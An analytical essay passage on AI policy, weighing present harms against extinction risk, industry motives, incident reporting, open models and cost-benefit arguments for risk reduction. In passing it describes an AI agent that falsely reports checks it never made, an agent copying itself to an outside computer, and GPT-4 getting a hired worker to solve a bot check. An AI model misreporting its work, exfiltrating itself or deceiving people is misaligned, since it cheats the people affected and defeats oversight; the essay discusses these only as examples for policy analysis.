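The summit even gave critics an audience. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke in London on its first day and asked, of an old man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Without the summit, far fewer reporters would have been there to hear her.

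The legal record is mixed, but most of it suggests that concern about long-run risk has not crowded out action on present harms. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. At the end of that month Biden issued his executive order, which dealt with present harms as well as the largest models, and she called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so laws that passed are better evidence. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and two weeks later he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots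 to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

Evidence from environmental policy supports the same conclusion. Air pollution's share of deaths worldwide has fallen over the past three decades, while concern about the climate grew. Exposure to outdoor air pollution has also fallen in richer countries over the past decade, though it has hardly changed in poorer ones. These trends are evidence against Wakefield's claim in *Frontier Panic* (2026) that alarm about the climate displaced an older environmentalism concerned with clean air and water. Governments plainly did not forget about air pollution, though they might have reduced it faster if they had thought less about carbon dioxide.

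Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, has said publicly that he was wrong to fear that concern about long-run risk would distract from present harms. He thinks this has happened neither in individual opinion nor in the coalitions that influence policy. He says that people who work on safety and people who work on ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to work together. Some people who fear extinction now make the reverse complaint, that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns about bias and stopped listening to both groups.

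### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The warnings could help AI companies even if present harms still received the same share of hearings and grants. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, critics think a public fixated on the apocalypse notices less of the damage companies are already doing. Technology leaders reply that they are simply warning people and that safety is a priority for them both now and in the future. Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, saying that companies tell the public to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

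Fear of AI may also work as advertising, since a system that could outwit humanity could presumably also do ordinary business work. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives the example of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, tests and failures. The card for GPT-4 included a story in which the model got a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but it left out the prompts and other help that the model had received from humans. According to the article, companies published these cards voluntarily, although the cards look like the warnings that drug makers must print.

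It is fair to criticise the omission, because readers will overestimate a model if they do not know how much help it had. The point about volunteering is weaker than it was, since California now requires large developers to publish information about the risks of their new models. Frightening material also does not reliably help sales, because a hospital that reads about a model deceiving people may buy a different one.

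The signatories' conduct also raises doubts about their sincerity. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None of them did. This is consistent with insincerity, but also with a sincere belief that a more reckless rival would take their place. Even if Bengio is right to reject this excuse, the executives could deserve blame without lying about what they fear.

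Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have a new strategy, which is to publicise a future harm rather than cast doubt on a present one. In Kayser-Bril's view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they build.

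His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a September 2023 speech, she repeated the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk and, seconds later, praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had accepted in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The speech shows that the warning had reached the top of the EU, but the rest of the account is less well supported. Von der Leyen also called for the AI Act to be adopted quickly, and wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it took effect. That autumn, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models, but they failed. The Commission proposed postponing much of the Act only in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the reasons it cited were the cost to business and unfinished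 technical standards rather than extinction.

The outcome of that proposal looks more like distraction than anything Kayser-Bril describes. The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, while those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Europeans therefore got rules on catastrophic risk before most of the rules on hiring. But the amending law also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Businesses had objected to the high-risk rules because of their cost, and would have done so even if nobody had raised catastrophic risk.

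Binding rules can also benefit a company if its rivals find them harder to meet. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that the American government license the organisations it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat". They could keep out developers who cannot afford the tests. Accusing a company of using licensing to limit competition is different from accusing it of using voluntary rules to avoid regulation, and critics who make both accusations should say when each applies.

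The best evidence of the companies' interests is how they responded when legislators proposed a binding law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic won changes to it and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI's opposition, a year after Altman had proposed licences, fits the suspicion that executives would rather warn about AI than be bound by law, though Anthropic's position fits it less well. Loi and colleagues say that companies are free to talk about superintelligence because it threatens no profits in the near term, since either it stays controllable or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. That overlooks the laws that legislators may pass before then, such as the bill the companies fought over in California.

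Many people in the industry reject the warnings altogether, some of them in the critics' own words. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all one's time debating extinction. A company whose product could face a licensing law has an obvious interest in making this argument. In government, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. Critics on the left had made a similar accusation.

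Wakefield agrees with AlgorithmWatch that the warnings give authority to laboratories and safety organisations, but she wants less control of AI, while AlgorithmWatch wants more. She fears that safety rules will turn AI from a field open to experiment into a service run by a few companies, and that safety may be used to justify a surveillance state. Warnings of extinction have probably helped the heads of a few leading companies to be heard, and may help those companies again if the resulting rules are expensive. But the warnings have been of little use to the industry as a whole, which has spent much of its effort resisting them.

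### A report that two kinds of researcher could use

People who disagree about warnings of long-run risk may still want the same law. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI agent to check claims, and the agent starts to report checks it never made. Three thousand people lose their payments. Their lawyers want to know which decisions were wrong so the office can restore the money. Researchers who worry about loss of control want to know why the agent claimed to have done the work, and whether a more capable version might do the same with a safety test. One report could serve both groups if it covered what the agent did, which model it ran on, how many people lost money and how staff found out.

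Whether anyone writes that report depends on the wording of the law. The developer would probably not have to file one under SB 53, since nobody was injured and the losses are far below a billion dollars. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so wrongly stopping someone's benefits could count. A measure that could help with present harms can therefore fail to help only because its drafters were thinking about catastrophes. Legislators could correct this by changing a definition, which is much easier than founding a new agency.

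A broader duty has drawbacks. An office that receives ten thousand reports about unfair decisions may overlook the one about an agent copying itself to an outside computer, so it would need to sort reports as they arrive. Claimants should learn what happened to them, but a full account of a break-in could help the next attacker. The office could publish who and how many people were harmed, and keep the method confidential until someone has fixed the flaw.

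Reporting smaller harms may also help prevent the largest ones. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe is one version of this argument. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that present AI can feed rivalry between states, strengthen surveillance and give companies more power over governments. This would make it what Ord calls an existential risk factor, which, like a war between great powers, makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being one itself. In 2021, for example, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached an agreement. If companies can resist a government's rules in this way, the government will also find it harder to stop them from training a dangerous model.

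Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also think that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. Even Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, leaving the world unable to cooperate against existential threats. These arguments show that work on present harms can reduce existential risk, but not by how much. A funder who cares only about extinction might accept both arguments and still find that a million dollars reduces the risk more when spent on guarding a laboratory than on stopping benefit errors.

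### Models that anyone can download

Open models divide people more deeply. A developer who releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and change it. The developer cannot recall the weights once many people have copied them, whereas a company can switch off access to a model on its own servers. Users can also retrain an open model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Someone who fears that a model could help a small group make a pathogen therefore has a strong reason to forbid the release of its weights.

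Many people who work on present harms have reasons to want AI models released openly. They can test an open model for bias without asking the company's permission, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it themselves. Small firms can build on it without depending on three or four American companies. Victims of an attack can use it to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did. A ban on open release would leave all of this to the companies that critics already consider too powerful.

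But openness also causes harm now. People have used open image models to make pornography of classmates and colleagues, and no company can cancel the account of somebody who runs the model at home. A campaigner against deepfakes may therefore want the same restriction as somebody who fears a pandemic, and a small business may oppose them both. The disagreement is partly about when the harm happens and partly about who should have the power to stop it.

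Legislators could reduce the conflict by restricting only models that, in tests, give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Most models would stay open, so most researchers of bias would lose little. But more models would cross that threshold every year as ordinary ones improved, and somebody would have to run the tests. If the leading companies ran them, the restrictions would again protect those companies from competitors, as Mostaque described.

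Other measures fall between these two cases.

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can show that a system rejects one group more often | Can show that a model evades its controls | Auditors need different skills and data |
| Liability | Pays victims and makes carelessness expensive | Deters smaller accidents, but nobody can sue after extinction | Little |
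| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report bias or wage theft | Lets staff report skipped tests | Laws may protect only reports about catastrophe, as SB 53 does |
| Pause in training | Leaves systems already in use as they are | Gives researchers and legislators time | Campaigners may spend their influence on the pause alone |
| Secrecy about models | Stops outsiders from checking training data | Keeps dangerous models from thieves | Direct |

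The pause letter of March 2023 avoided some of this conflict because its signatories also asked for audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI, which would have helped people whom AI was already harming. Hardly anyone remembers these requests, because the pause took nearly all the attention even though both were in the same one-page letter. This gives the critics some support.

Secrecy is harder to settle. Hanna and Bender complain that nobody could check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company would not describe its training data. A company can protect a model from thieves and still let approved outsiders inspect the data, but someone has to choose those outsiders.

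### Agreement without shared reasons

Before the quarrel became as public as it is now, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that the two groups cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. People who cannot agree on principles may still agree on a particular rule, each for their own reasons. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They recommend such an agreement only when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

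They suggested four subjects for AI:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate from disinformation;
- limits on systems that let governments or companies shape what people see and want.

One person may worry about advertisers using AI to manipulate customers, and another about a regime using AI manipulation to make its values permanent. Both could vote for the same limit on such tools.

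Stix and Maas also argue from history that divided experts lose influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. From the 1950s, scientists who opposed missile defences persuaded officials of their view and helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting them.

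These cases are better evidence for cooperation than for agreement without shared reasons. Opponents of missile defence shared the theory that defences would make nuclear war more likely. The Asilomar organisers reached agreement partly by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory accidents. This narrow agenda led to good safety rules. Critics of the Bletchley summit complained about a similar narrowing, although at Asilomar the immediate danger crowded out the distant ones.

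Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose may break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where it ends. It may also stop a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. If the text is vague, it may produce another list of principles that no regulator can apply. They therefore want the parties to agree on a specific measure, such as a certificate that requires named tests, rather than a phrase like "responsible AI".

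Stix and Maas's first suggestion has held up worst. In 2021 it seemed plausible that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-run risk would both favour more caution about releasing research and models, but open models have since become one of the main things they disagree about. Incident reporting would have been a better choice, because each group can use the other's reports. Biden's executive order came close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, since it contained measures for both groups and required neither to accept the other's reasons. It lasted 15 months. Perhaps no order would have survived the change of president, but few of its supporters had any reason to defend the parts that the other group wanted.

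Some critics would refuse such an agreement in any case. Hanna and Bender object to citing extinction as a reason at all, because they think every official mention of it adds to the companies' authority. They could still support a law on incident reports if its preamble did not mention extinction, and people who fear extinction would lose nothing by leaving it out.

Agreement on a measure also does not settle how to divide the money. Suppose legislators pass a reporting law for all serious harms and give the new office 50 inspectors. Its director must decide how many will investigate lost benefits and how many will investigate AI agents that escape from tests, and the director needs the reasons that everyone agreed not to discuss to make that decision.

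## How irreversible and distant losses are weighed

A director who has to divide 50 inspectors between lost benefits and escaping AI agents must weigh a harm that is happening now against a small chance of a far larger one. The right division depends partly on how bad the larger harm would be, and on whether the death of everyone is much worse than the death of nearly everyone.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

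In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the surviving 1 per cent could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

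Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They left out the cause of the catastrophe and lowered the 99 per cent to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and these participants then said which difference was greater. The table gives the percentage who chose the second difference, between the 80 per cent catastrophe and extinction, and so counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

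| What participants read | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23 | 19 |
| The same, but with zebras dying instead of people | 44 | 35 |
| The same, but with people made sterile instead of killed | 47 | 29 |
| The outcomes with a reminder of the long-run consequences | 50 | 39 |
| The outcomes with a long and very happy future for any survivors | 77 | 67 |

Parfit had predicted the first row correctly. The next two rows suggest a reason, which is that people think mainly about the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent already has most of the victims. When nobody dies, or only zebras do, the loss of the future is easier to notice. (Among Americans the effect of sterility was not statistically significant.)

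The last two rows need more careful interpretation. The reminder told participants to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, and some may have taken this as a hint about the right answer, though half the Britons still did not change their minds. The happy future had no wars, crime or sadness, which nobody can promise. That result shows that people care how good the future would be, and someone who expects surveillance and poverty may reasonably answer differently.

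Schubert and colleagues also surveyed people who had named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered without a prompt, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This fits Cremer and Kemp's complaint that people who study these risks have unusual values, though the public moves some way towards those values when somebody mentions the long run.

People's views of how bad extinction would be do not determine what they would give up to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans surveyed agreed that reducing extinction risk should be governments' very highest priority. When other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction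 this century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to be the top priority.

The researchers then gave some people 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size, but this did not change the priority they gave to preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason for doubt. On a scale from −3 to +3, people who had received no training or other intervention leaned towards preventing extinction in one experiment (0.54) and towards current problems in a different experiment two months later (−0.68). The questions came in a different order in the two experiments, so priorities may depend more on what people have just been asked than on any settled view.

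### Counting only people now alive

The sum that participants learned in the training is the starting point for most economists. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its size, so the benefit of making it less likely is

benefit = Δp × N × V

where Δp is the fall in probability, N is the number of people who would die and V is the value of saving one life.

Economists estimate V from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. American agencies mostly base their estimates on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. They call the result the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical figure.

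A programme that cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States, at $10 million per life (0.001 × 340 million × $10 million). This figure excludes people abroad and people not yet born.

The method works only for small changes in risk, which are usually all that a government can buy. Valuing every American at $10 million would give a total of $3,400 trillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year, and people cannot pay more than they have.

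In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for strong government action does not depend on the longtermist premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. To support this, they use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85 per cent that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

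They list measures the American government could take, including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using a low value of $7 million per life, they put the benefit at $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and is discounted by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

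The weakest number is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This mostly restates the estimate rather than supporting it. Under their cautious assumptions, the package fails the test if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

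For AI, though, the argument depends less on that number. The package allocates nearly all its money to biological threats and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Using the same values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by one chance in 65,000. A sceptic who thinks the danger from AI is small could accept that, provided the money had some effect.

### Adding future generations

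Counting only people alive today leaves out future people, who mattered most to Parfit. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, 100 million lives. His estimates are far larger if people settle other planets or if future minds run on computers.

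To reach this result, he assumes that lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. He presents these assumptions as a simplified version of one class of moral theories, without trying to prove them. His resulting rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends.

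With Bostrom's numbers, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves, on average, 8 million people now alive and 10 trillion future ones. Since the future lives saved outnumber the present ones by more than a million to one, almost any sacrifice by the living seems worth making. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might build isolated underground colonies to restart civilisation after a disaster. It might also pay scientists to stay away from any technology with a slight risk, and fund this by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would remove such a government. That would not prove the moral premise false, but Shulman and Thornley are asking what a democracy could adopt and keep.

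They also claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures are cheap and later ones add less. In their illustration, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer research halves the first chance and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

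This may not hold for AI. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right that only a halt would prevent extinction, cheap measures would not remove most of the risk. But anyone who believes this also thinks a halt would lower the risk by tens of percentage points. If each point is worth $34 trillion, a halt would be justified even at enormous cost, counting only the benefit to living Americans.

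Concern for future generations makes more difference to the case for measures that do little for people alive today, such as a refuge from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on such measures on how much citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, challenges the huge numbers without disputing Bostrom's moral assumptions. If every century of human life has the same value v, and every century brings the same probability r of extinction, the expected value of the future is

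v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r, the risk in each century, is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth nearly a thousand centuries. If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four, because a world that survives this century will probably be lost soon afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth half a per cent of one century. On this model, people who think the danger is very high therefore have less reason to call reducing it astronomically valuable.

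This conclusion doesn't hold if the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent after this century, the same cut would be worth a full century, 200 times as much. The paper argues that this "time of perils" hypothesis is poorly supported. It is at least coherent for AI, since a trustworthy superintelligence might help to control other dangers, but anyone who relies on the hypothesis has to explain why no later technology would be as dangerous. Even if the hypothesis is wrong, the cut would be worth half a per cent of a century, equivalent to 50 million lives if 10 billion people live in that century. So although the model gives good reason to distrust estimates with 16 zeros, it is not a good reason to spend nothing.

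### What a loss is worth a century early

Governments usually count a future cost or benefit for less than a present one. With a yearly discount rate d, a loss t years away keeps this share of its weight:

1 ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ

| Years until the loss | At 1 per cent | At 3 per cent | At 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 51% |
| 50 | 61% | 23% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |

Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses discount rates of 2 and 3 per cent, while the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try 3 and 7. At 3 per cent, a billion deaths a hundred years from now count for as much as 52 million today, and at 7 per cent for about 1.2 million.

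Some reasons for discounting apply to money but do not show that a death matters less because it happens later. Money can earn a return, so a government that needs a dollar in 2050 can set aside less than a dollar now. Later generations may also be richer, and an extra dollar helps a rich person less. Impatience is a reason to enjoy one's own benefits sooner, but it can hardly justify giving a stranger's death a twentieth of the weight of a death today because the stranger will live in the next century.

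Discounting has little effect on the case for guarding against a disaster in the next ten years, since even at 7 per cent a year a loss ten years away still counts for half. It drastically weakens Bostrom's argument, because an endless future in which each year has the same value is worth only 100 years when discounted at 1 per cent, and about 33 at 3 per cent. The 10¹⁶ lives therefore matter only to someone who discounts future lives at a rate very close to zero.

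### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Another reason to discount the future is that it may never come. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how this affects people who believe humanity may die out. In their model, M is the probability that humanity dies out in a given year, m is the probability that an individual dies from some other cause, and b is the birth rate. The discount factor is the weight a person gives to next year compared with this one.

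Selfish person: (1 − M) × (1 − m)

Person who cares equally about descendants: (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying in an extinction and dying while others survive. Someone who cares about descendants does, because surviving children can enjoy what a dead parent saved. If the population is constant, births exactly offset deaths, and the second formula reduces to 1 − M. Extinction has no such offset, because it leaves nobody to inherit.

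Someone who comes to believe extinction is more likely should become more impatient. If a person who cares about descendants raises their estimate of the extinction risk, M, from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the weight they give a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 to about 60 per cent of its full value. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the less incentive there is to invest in avoiding it.

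The formulas do not fully support that conclusion. The people in the model cannot change M and only decide how much a future benefit is worth given that danger. Growiec and Prettner concede that the logic fails if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk, and they call this the only exception. But this exception covers every measure against extinction that its supporters expect to work.

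A greater danger can make prevention more attractive when spending can lower the risk. For example, a treaty that removed a tenth of a one-off danger would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points if the danger were 1 per cent, but by a full point if it were 10 per cent. The danger still makes measures that take decades to work less attractive, because humanity may not last long enough to benefit.

The result applies best to investments that have nothing to do with extinction. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2035 has little reason to save for a pension or build a sea wall for 2080. A warning might therefore make people neglect the future in general if it offers no believable remedy. Growiec and Prettner's work is purely theoretical. A review they cite found that people in experiments discount money and health by an average of about 33 per cent a year, so a one-point change in M could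 easily go unnoticed.

### How much spending Jones can justify

The economist Charles Jones lets spending lower the risk. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, people face a single danger at the end of a period of about ten years, and they can give up consumption beforehand to reduce it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × L

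Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, L is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.018, so people should spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. If the risk is half as large, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. If people also care about one future generation as large as their own, it rises to 29.5 per cent. Across 10 million runs with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a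 third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent.

The large figures in this version, from March 2025, are inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure the benefit in single years of income and the cost in ten-year periods, which would make the benefit look about ten times too large. Under the assumptions of the main case, even the first dollar spent would return only about 40 cents to people who care only about themselves.

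A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth spending if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the money has to remove about a twelfth of it. Nobody knows whether it could, but the first few billion dollars, spent on neglected research and on guarding models, would probably reduce the risk more than the last few billion. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI is about $30 per American. There is therefore a strong case for spending far more than governments do now. The case for spending a tenth of the economy depends on a much higher risk, a much more effective remedy, or giving more weight to people abroad and people not yet born. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number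 was.

### When waiting is worth it

A company can reduce the risk from a new system by spending money on safeguards or by delaying the system until it knows more. Delay matters most when the company could not undo the damage afterwards. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

A hypothetical system earns 10 if its developer deploys it now. It later turns out to be either safe, with probability 0.9 and a gain of 100, or disastrous, with probability 0.1 and a loss of 500. A developer that waits gives up the first 10.

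| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) | 50 |
| Wait, find out, and deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and deploy anyway | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) | 40 |

Waiting is the best choice if the developer learns in the meantime which kind of system it has, because it then avoids the disaster and gains 40 compared with deploying now. If the developer learns nothing, waiting is the worst choice, since it takes the same gamble later and loses 10 by the delay.

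A delay may not settle the matter. If q is the probability that it does, waiting is worth 40 + 50q, which is better than deploying now when q is greater than 0.2. In this example, a delay is worthwhile even if it will probably teach the developer nothing, because the disaster is much larger than the income lost. A permanent prohibition is worth 0, less than any of the three choices.

Waiting is valuable because the loss can't be reversed. If the developer could withdraw a bad system early and limit the loss to 50, deploying now would be worth 95, slightly more than waiting to find out. A company may be able to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, at least while the model stays under control, but it can't recall weights it has published.

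Campaigners for a pause should therefore say what researchers would learn during it. A six-month pause, which the March 2023 letter called for, could be long enough to test whether a particular model helps people make biological weapons, but hardly long enough to learn how to control a superintelligence. The signatories of the October 2025 statement made broad scientific agreement on safety one condition for lifting their prohibition, but scientists may never agree. Some things can also be learned only by using a model, and for those a small trial is better than waiting or releasing the model generally. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mythos to selected partners first.

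The example also assumes that one developer controls the outcome. If a rival releases the same system in the meantime, the cautious company loses its 10 and people still suffer the disaster. Waiting can also do irreversible damage. If AI would speed up a cure for cancer, patients whom an earlier cure would have saved could die during the delay. Jones describes an earlier model of his in which people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it also makes them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of that model for non-economists, adds the possibility of pausing deployment to work on safety. It also allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people lose less by waiting. Jones also cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that adopting a transformative technology later can be best when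 its harms are irreversible.

### Precaution without paralysis

Some people would rather follow a rule, such as the precautionary principle, than calculate. Its strictest form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that this would forbid every course of action, including the ban itself. For example, banning an AI system might prevent a new disease but also prevent the discovery of a vaccine.

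In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends narrower rules. He argues that governments should pay something extra to avoid irreversible harm, because keeping their options open has value ("option value"). For catastrophic harm, he argues that they should start from the expected loss and add a margin of safety, much as householders pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. Governments should still count the costs of a precaution and the new risks it creates.

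In the invented example, the strict principle could forbid the system forever and forgo all its benefits. Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm would support giving up as much as 40 for a delay that is sure to bring knowledge, and nothing for one that is sure not to. To add a margin of safety, a cautious government could count the loss of 500 as 1,000. Deploying now would then be worth 0 and deploying later without knowledge −10, so the government would insist on finding out first. The weakness of this rule is that it does not set the size of the margin. If the government counted the loss as 600, it would still allow immediate deployment, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about the margin.

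Maximin, the most cautious rule, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Sunstein would consider it only when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst case is terrible and avoiding it would not require too great a sacrifice. Bostrom rejects maximin, even though he wants extinction risk to dominate moral decisions. Every option carries some risk of extinction, so all options have the same worst case. Maximin would therefore recommend whatever is best if the end is near, and Bostrom's example is partying. Sunstein's version avoids this absurdity by comparing only dangers that a policy can change, but somebody has to decide which dangers those are.

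### Harms that no sum can excuse

Every calculation so far adds up gains and losses across different people. Many critics of the extinction warnings reject this method. Suppose the police arrest a man because a face-recognition program misidentified him, and he spends a week in jail. An official tells him that the money for checking the program went to AI safety research, which prevents a larger expected loss. He can answer that the state had no right to jail him, however much other people benefit.

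Philosophers have made the same point in general terms. John Rawls complained that utilitarians treat the losses of one person and the gains of another as if they belonged to a single life. Robert Nozick regarded rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. On these views, a wrongful arrest is an injustice that the state must stop and put right, and it is a mistake to weigh it against benefits to others.

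Governments sometimes put a price on such wrongs. Shulman and Thornley mention that the US Department of Justice estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape and used the figure to justify a rule against rape in prisons. The rule was good, but a prisoner's protection should surely not depend on what strangers say they would pay for it.

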